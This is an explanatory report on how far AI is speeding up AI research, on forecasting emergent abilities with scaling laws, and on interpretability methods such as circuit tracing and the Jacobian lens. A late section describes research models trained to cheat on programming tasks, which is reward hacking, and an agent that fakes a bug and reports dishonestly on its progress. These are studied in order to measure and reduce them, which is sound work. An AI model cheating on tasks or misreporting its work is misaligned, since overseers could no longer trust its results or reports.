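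Even if 12 is accurate for some kinds of work, the company would speed up much less. Suppose that this work takes up a share s of the time a research project needs, and everything else, such as waiting for experiments to run, takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/12).

With s = 0.44, the result is about 1.7, the same as AI's contribution in the example above. The staff estimate and METR's could both be right if AI had transformed a little under half of the process. If all other work stayed the same, even completing that 44% instantly would make the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

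Counting output instead of asking people has its own problems. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, infers that researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive overall. He reasons that if coding once took half of their time and the other half hadn't become faster, even instant coding could only have doubled their output. This assumes that each piece of research still needs about the same amount of code. If AI makes code so easy to produce that people write far more of it for each result, an eightfold increase would imply a much smaller productivity gain. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

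Surveys probably overstate the benefit of AI, and the best method would be an experiment that forbids AI on randomly chosen tasks. METR has run such experiments with software developers, but they are getting harder to do. One developer told METR (2026) that he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, because he might have to do them by hand. Experiments may now understate the benefit because they leave out the tasks where AI helps most.

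### OpenAI's different explanation

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in compute. He credits automation with less of it, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. METR, by contrast, attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and none of it to faster compute growth.

The two explanations can both be correct because they concern different companies and measurements. A much larger training run can lower pretraining loss all at once, and OpenAI may have returned to larger runs after several years of relying on post-training. METR measured benchmark scores, which also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and AI may have helped more with those. The categories also overlap, because AI may have sped up OpenAI's long-term research.

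Neither company has shown what would have happened without AI assistance. Pachocki's attribution is a judgment, made in a footnote without supporting figures. METR is independent and saw far more data, but its 80% figure is also a judgment.

OpenAI's data on its own agents, whose success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, fit the idea that AI mostly assists. An agent that fails half the time can't replace a researcher, but it can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the person takes over after a failure, the average time is

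1/3 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 1.95 hours,

which is about 1.5 times faster than working alone. With the March success rate, the gain would be only about 1.1 times. Doubling the success rate thus turns a minor convenience into a substantial speed-up, though real tasks can take much longer to check.

Naam's criticism that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work doesn't rule out an acceleration. If a chart overstated every time horizon by a factor of 40, the horizons would still double at the correct rate. The exaggeration would have to grow over time to create a false acceleration, which could happen if developers increasingly trained models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. METR's warning about verifiable tasks partly concerns this risk, and data like OpenAI's would help check for it at Anthropic.

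### What the companies withhold

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgment far more than is ideal. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models.

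ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports how Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Competitors could use a description of which methods worked, so this concern is reasonable, but it applies less clearly to a single measure of progress. Pachocki considered the same risk before publishing OpenAI's losses and decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz suggests that securities law may also make it hard for Anthropic to publish such figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

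Secrecy has already affected what the public knew about the pace of research. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

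The difference matters because Anthropic uses these estimates to judge risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress in the coming weeks.

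### What nobody knows yet

Publishing everything would settle only some of these questions. Outsiders could check the 1.9-fold estimate, see how compute had grown and compare Anthropic's pretraining loss with OpenAI's. They would still have to infer how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR's researchers saw the redacted evidence and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit it together.

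AI's contribution to research is hard to measure partly because researchers now use AI at almost every stage. A researcher might have an idea in conversation with a model, use agents to code the experiment, and then interpret the results alone. There is no obvious way to divide the credit for the final improvement, and records of who wrote which lines of code don't help much.

Anthropic could get closer to an answer with an ablation. It could list the changes to a training recipe that came mainly from AI, retrain smaller models without them and measure how much compute efficiency they lose. This would estimate the value of AI's ideas, but not of the time AI saved people in testing their own ideas, which may be the larger benefit while AI is mostly an assistant. To measure that, Anthropic would have to make some teams work without AI for months, which a company competing at the frontier has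 little reason to do.

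## Tests of whether new abilities can be predicted

Developers can use a scaling law to forecast a model's loss before training it. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is harder, because average loss is a poor guide to performance on any one task. Since 2022, researchers have tested several ways of forecasting abilities. Some forecasts were off by a few percentage points, and others failed to predict the change in ability at all.

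### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10^23 FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored far above it.

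A model's failure at a task could mislead even its developers about what similar models could do with more compute. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later scored above chance.

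Wei and colleagues also warned that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed. In one study, training on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same training to work in smaller models with a different design.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had been improving gradually and that all-or-nothing scoring had hidden it. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. The table shows this probability for a ten-token answer.

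| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

As per-token accuracy rises smoothly from 0.60 to 0.95, the success rate on the whole answer rises a hundredfold, from 0.6% to 60%. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.6% has a 55% chance of getting every question wrong and appearing to have no ability at all.

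Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Every model also scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring once they added many more questions. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the reported cases. More than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. On several multiple-choice tasks, the jumps in LaMDA's performance disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

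### What the objection leaves standing

The objection explains why a score can jump while the model improves gradually, but the jump still matters. Many tasks, like the 100-step task considered earlier, are useful only if every step is right. At a success rate of 0.6%, a user would need about 165 attempts on average to get one correct answer, and at 60% fewer than two. The task therefore goes from impractical to practical over a fairly narrow range of scale, even if nothing abrupt happens inside the model.

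Forecasters also have to convert a smooth measure into a prediction of task scores. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on correct answers kept improving in six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not work out from this where the scores would start to rise. For the example in the table above, a forecaster would need to know how per-token accuracy grows with scale, how many tokens the answer needs, and how independent the errors are.

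Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models give to wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.35 answers correctly if the other three get 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.40. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change.

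Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, two similar sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps, citing sharp changes in the loss on individual examples within single training runs. Researchers still can't tell in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in how the model does the task.

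### The forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

OpenAI also tried to predict an ability, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python programs. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and fitted

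−average(ln pass rate) = α × C^−k,

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. This avoids much of the trouble with all-or-nothing scoring. A model that improves from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100 would probably fail a single-attempt test both times, but the logarithm of its pass rate rises from −6.9 to −4.6. The drawback is that every small model has to solve every problem at least once, which can take a very large number of attempts.

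OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results the report graphs, and almost as accurate for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The forecast succeeded, but it covered problems that much weaker models could already solve occasionally. It provided little information about the hardest problems, where a new ability would be most likely to appear. The published forecasts also didn't cover the exams that made GPT-4 famous. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for GPT-3.5.

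In at least one case, extrapolation would have predicted a decline where performance improved. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when the prompt also gives the outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

### Predicting one test from others

Outside researchers can't train a series of small models of increasing size for each question, but they can test the hundreds of models already public. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Three combined measures accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and a single measure of general ability accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family,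 general ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three measures to the score on a harder task. For most tests they fitted the curve using only the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and used it to predict the scores of the 30 larger ones. The method worked well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It could often locate the steep part of the curve from models only slightly better than chance. Forecasts based on training compute alone had much larger errors.

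Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers also used the results of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. That test is less convincing because it held out only two models on one benchmark and one on the other.

The method's main limitation is that it relies on a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so forecasting the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet requires forecasting those scores first, for instance from compute within the same model family. The results show that abilities are strongly correlated, so a model that does well on general tests will probably be able to unscramble words, but they don't show when such a model will arrive. The method also needs at least a few models that have begun to succeed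 at a task, because there is no curve to fit for an ability that no model has shown.

### How often scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a benchmark score follows loss in a simple way. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, looking for a relationship such as

score = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x is the loss on a fixed body of text and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

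Small differences in set-up could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices. Measuring loss on different text could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% figure depends on one family of curves and one collection of models, so it isn't the share of abilities that anyone could predict. Sudden S-shaped rises also count as irregular, even though Ruan and colleagues forecast several of them. In one study, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Still, the result means that developers can't assume without checking that a given task will follow the curve.

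Results are much more regular when tasks are combined. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five language benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss, regardless of the model's size or how its developers had stretched their training data. Small models scored near zero on harder tests such as HumanEval, so the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer for those tests instead. That loss also followed a single curve, but this does not show how to predict actual success from the likelihood a model assigns to the correct answer.

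*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes, designs and tokenisers differ. Developers can therefore compare two designs by training both on the same data and seeing which reaches the lower loss. But they can't use this evidence to predict which abilities will come with a loss that no model has reached. It also applies only when the training data stays the same, and companies change their data between models.

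Forecasting that loss from small experiments is possible but requires care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 training configurations at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were far more sensitive to their settings than large ones.

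Even a good fit gives less certain predictions the further it is extrapolated, because any error in the exponent has a larger effect with each tenfold increase in compute (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). If the exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted gap between the loss and its floor is off by about 2% after one tenfold increase and about 10% after four, which is the difference in compute between GPT-4 and the small models used to forecast it.

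### Looking for better signals

A model may be able to predict the next step of a solution long before it can produce the whole solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this idea to get more information from each problem. They gave models solutions written by stronger models and measured how well each model predicted each token, for example by how often the actual token was among its five most likely guesses. Some versions of the measure gave extra weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain.

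They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish copies saved during training. They used copies from the first 80,000 training steps to predict the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. The table gives the prediction errors in percentage points for four of the tests and the average across all ten.

| Test | New measure | Loss | Compute |
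|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new measure more than halved the average error, mainly by avoiding the misses of around ten points that the other methods sometimes made. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and a forecaster couldn't have known in advance which five. The forecasts also covered only one training run, with the design and training recipe already settled. Predicting the next generation of models is harder, and Patel and colleagues did not test accuracy forecasts on difficult reasoning problems or on agents.

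Chance can also affect when a model learns a particular ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined several small Pythia models, using ten copies of each that differed only in their random starting points. Copies of the same model learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers at different points in training, and some of the smallest never did. All ten copies learned the task at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, and larger models learned it earlier on average. From a model's size, data and compute, one could reasonably estimate how likely it was to learn the task, but not exactly when it would.

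Researchers can better estimate when a model will gain an ability if they know what must develop first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated pattern. This skill relies on a component that forms earlier and passes on information about the preceding token. The models learned the skill in nearly the same order as they formed the component (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed 975 steps before the skill appeared, or about 15% of the training run.

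To check for false alarms, Howe also built 33 models that could not learn the skill, a precaution few such studies take. But this is a single-author preprint on small models, and the method works only for an ability that someone has already named and whose precursor is known. Researchers have no comparable precursor for proving a new theorem.

### The record of human forecasters

Human forecasters can consider things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a promising new training method, but their record is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked panels of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) to predict benchmark results, and the panels have tended to underestimate progress.

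One question in its 2022 tournament was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts had put it at 8.6%. Both groups also gave fairly low probabilities to the scores that models reached on MATH and MMLU. Much of the later progress in mathematics came from combining reinforcement learning with long chains of thought, and in 2022 the forecasters had no way of knowing how well that would work.

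Forecasters who expect fast progress have instead overestimated its speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. This benchmark tests how well models fix real faults in open-source software. Scores did rise, but the best were about 75% in August and passed 80% only in November.

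These examples don't establish how accurate human forecasters generally are. Questions about several benchmarks in the same years are not independent tests, because one unexpected method can raise all the scores. A panel that did not foresee reasoning models would have been wrong on most of its mathematics questions for the same reason.

### Why averages are easier to predict

Forecasting errors partly cancel when test scores are averaged. If forecasts for ten tests have independent errors of about 6 percentage points each, the forecast for their average will typically miss by about 6/√10, or 1.9 points. Averaging helps less when the errors have a common cause, so a new training method can still surprise someone who forecasts only a general index.

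An average can also rise smoothly when its parts improve in jumps, as in Michaud and colleagues' theory of skills. Suppose 100 abilities each appear suddenly, at times spread evenly over three years. Their total would grow by about three a month, and a forecaster could extend that trend with some confidence. But with no other information, the forecaster could easily be wrong by a year about when any one ability would appear.

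The date when an ability will appear is especially hard to predict because loss falls so slowly with compute. In Chinchilla's formula, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power of −0.154. Suppose a forecaster estimates the loss at which an ability will appear, but the estimate could be wrong by 10% of the distance to the floor. The compute needed could then be higher or lower by a factor of 1.9. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the predicted date could be off by about five months either way. With an error of 30%, it could be off by just over a year. These figures assume that pretraining alone determines the date, although post-training matters too.

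In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that no one could predict the losses at which the company's models would gain their major abilities in mathematics and computer security. He expects further major abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

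## What examining models' internals explains

Forecasters study a model's loss and test scores, while interpretability researchers study the calculations that turn its input into output. A single answer takes billions of multiplications, and the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

To explain an ability fully, researchers would have to identify the features involved, which are pieces of information the model computes along the way, such as "this text is in French". They would also have to show how those features combine into an answer, through what they call a circuit, and explain how training built that circuit and why it appeared when it did. Researchers have done all of this for a few tiny models. For large models, they have a partial account of the features and circuits but can explain very little about how training produced them.

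### How researchers trace a calculation

Reading the activity in a layer's vectors one number at a time rarely helps, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is the overlap between features that Liu and Gore describe, with each concept spread over many neurons as a direction in the vector space. Researchers usually work in four steps:

1. **Decompose.** They train a second network to approximate the activity as f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction (a feature) and each f is its strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any given text.
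2. **Label.** They look at the texts in which a feature is active and work out what those texts have in common.
3. **Trace.** They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
4. **Intervene.** They suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

The intervention matters because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers may be able to identify a text's language from a model's activity, but that doesn't prove the model used that information.

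### Two early successes

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. After a few billion tokens of training, in-context learning improved abruptly, just as components called induction heads formed.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned Ada Quill, and the name "Ada" comes up again. In an early layer, one attention component has already added a record of the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Quill" includes "preceded by Ada". In a later layer, the induction head matches the new "Ada" to that record and makes "Quill" more likely. Howe later predicted the timing of this skill from its precursor.

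Models with only one layer can't link two components in this way, and they showed no sudden improvement. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved suddenly too. Removing induction heads from small trained models also eliminated much of their in-context learning. In larger models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

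In 2023, Nanda and colleagues explained a case of grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and learns to solve new ones only much later. They taught a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest until roughly 10,000 passes through the data.

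They found that the trained model placed each number on a circle, stored its position as a sine and a cosine, and combined the two positions with standard trigonometric formulas. It then scored every possible answer c to a + b by

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where the sum covers five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer, 37, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5, if the five terms count equally. For 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. Using several values of k makes the answer much clearer. With k = 1 alone, 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37.

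Nanda and colleagues then measured these waves throughout training. The circuit grew steadily while performance on new pairs was still poor, but memorised answers dominated the model's output. Weight decay favoured the circular method, which needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so training gradually removed the memorised answers and accuracy jumped. This gradual change inside the model produced a real jump in performance rather than one created by all-or-nothing scoring, because loss on the new pairs also fell sharply.

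This is about as complete as explanations of neural networks get. It was possible because the task is tiny and has an exact mathematical solution that the researchers could recognise. For a task like writing a good program, nobody has a formula to compare with what a large model does.

### Tracing one answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Two years later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the four steps to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation. In the approximation, 30 million features replaced the small networks in each layer. For each prompt, they copied the attention scores from the original model and added correction terms wherever the approximation's activity differed from the original's. No one can interpret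 the correction terms, but their size shows how much of the calculation the features miss.

When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to favour "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed Texas operated at the same time.

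The researchers then tested the trace in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

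Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even in those cases they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found that the model chose a rhyming word before it began a line of verse, but they saw this in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or their features may have missed the plan.

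### A store of intermediate results

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a cheaper method that needs no replacement model. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change to the vector there would alter the final vectors at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

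J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer).

Multiplying a layer's vector by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the layer's activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Most of the work was on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lists often contain the hidden steps of a calculation. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

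Across 50 two-step questions, replacing the hidden step with a random alternative produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, this swap took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that it doesn't change the answer directly. If it did, because the direction for "spider" already included a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

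The lens directions account for only a small part of the activity, but reasoning seems to depend heavily on them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by measuring the hidden concept with a separate method and splitting the result into a part the lens could describe and a remainder. The first part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variation, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder worked in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented it from influencing the first part.

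Other abilities don't need this store. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. Yet it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each position barely affected multiple-choice exams or judgments of sentiment, but the strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero.

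These removals help explain why longer reasoning works. They reduced the model's performance on school-level mathematics much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues infer that a model can write down intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold internally.

### How well the workspace claim holds up

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many specialised processes. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory see many parallels. They also point out that the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace are largely absent from a transformer.

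The claim about reasoning doesn't depend on that comparison. Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now heads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the openly available model Qwen 3.6 27B. In the commentary, he calls the evidence for a store of intermediate results overwhelming, but he isn't convinced of all the details. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, so the objection about "spider" and "8" may be right in some cases.

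Some of the original results are also weaker than the best examples suggest. If many parts of a model read from the same store, replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together, as it did in one example. But such swaps worked in 40% of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, or 53% at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

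### Comparing models before and after further training

Researchers can also use these methods to see what later training changes. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a base model, so pretraining alone can produce it, but post-training changed what it contained. For example, when a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the post-trained model was still processing the message, compared with "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model.

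Lindsey and colleagues had found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Post-training seemed to have formed a general feature for harmful requests by connecting features for particular kinds of harm that the model had already learned. Both results fit the view that post-training mostly reorganises what a model learned in pretraining. But they concern how a model treats its users, and the view might not be true of advanced mathematics.

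The comparison that most directly isolates the effect of reinforcement learning used a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. They first trained it on invented documents about cheating in programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on such tasks, which taught it to cheat. Safety training partly corrected this. Gurnee and colleagues gave a copy from each stage 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens. These words were almost absent in an ordinary model but common after training on the documents alone. Reinforcement learning made them more common, so in this case it amplified a tendency that was already present. Safety training then reduced them somewhat.

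The clearest link between training, internal change and behaviour comes from an experiment without reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to write short reflections on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. Average dishonesty, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 lens directions for words such as "honestly" raised it back to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second deception test, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

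Neither experiment shows how reinforcement learning makes a model better at mathematics or programming. Researchers could use the same design to investigate this by finding the internal changes that accompany a gain in mathematics, then removing them and measuring how much of the gain disappears.

### Why it is hard to know when an explanation is right

Current methods miss a lot. The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. Its output is also an unstructured list, so seeing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal how the model relates them. The researchers can't make sense of some lists.

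Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm. The lens finds variables. It shows that the model arrived at "spider", but not how it got there from a description of spinning webs. Attribution graphs, the traces that Lindsey and colleagues produced, are meant to reveal the algorithm, but they describe a replacement model that may reach the same answer in a different way.

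Interventions in the original model reduce this risk but don't remove it. Lindsey and colleagues held activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects before that layer will appear. They therefore treat changes in the model's final output as the most important check. They say their cases prove that certain mechanisms exist but don't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere.

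The field has no agreed standard for a correct explanation. Nanda and colleagues deleted nearly everything outside their proposed circuit for modular addition, and the model performed slightly better. No one can do this for a large model's general reasoning. When swapping part of a model's internal state has the predicted effect 70% of the time, the explanation may be right and the tools imprecise, or the model may often use a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues argue that a method, like a microscope, is best judged by what it discovers. This suits exploration, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between two explanations of the same behaviour.

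### Optimists and sceptics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that recent advances had put interpretability research on the right track. He set a goal for Anthropic of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, but warned that models might become extremely powerful before researchers could understand them.

The lens has since given readable results on models larger than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and an outside team has reproduced its main findings. Nanda reports that it also seems to work with little data, as few as 10 texts of 128 tokens each, and he wanted to replicate it for use on Google's Gemini models.

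However, Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise false alarms, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation. He sees it as a way to generate hypotheses that other methods must then test. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Researchers have become much better at finding clues inside models, but there is still little evidence that they can do so reliably, as Amodei's goal requires.

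### Does any of this explain why abilities grew?

Interpretability research has explained how some abilities work, but so far it has explained very little about why large models' abilities grew. Induction heads and modular addition are exceptions because researchers tracked the relevant circuit throughout training. The studies of Claude mostly examined finished models.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features shared between languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. They also found that the features Claude 3.5 Haiku used for arithmetic problems were active in quite different texts that required addition. More capable models may therefore do better partly because they apply the same general circuits to more situations. But the two models differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show that this caused the improvement.

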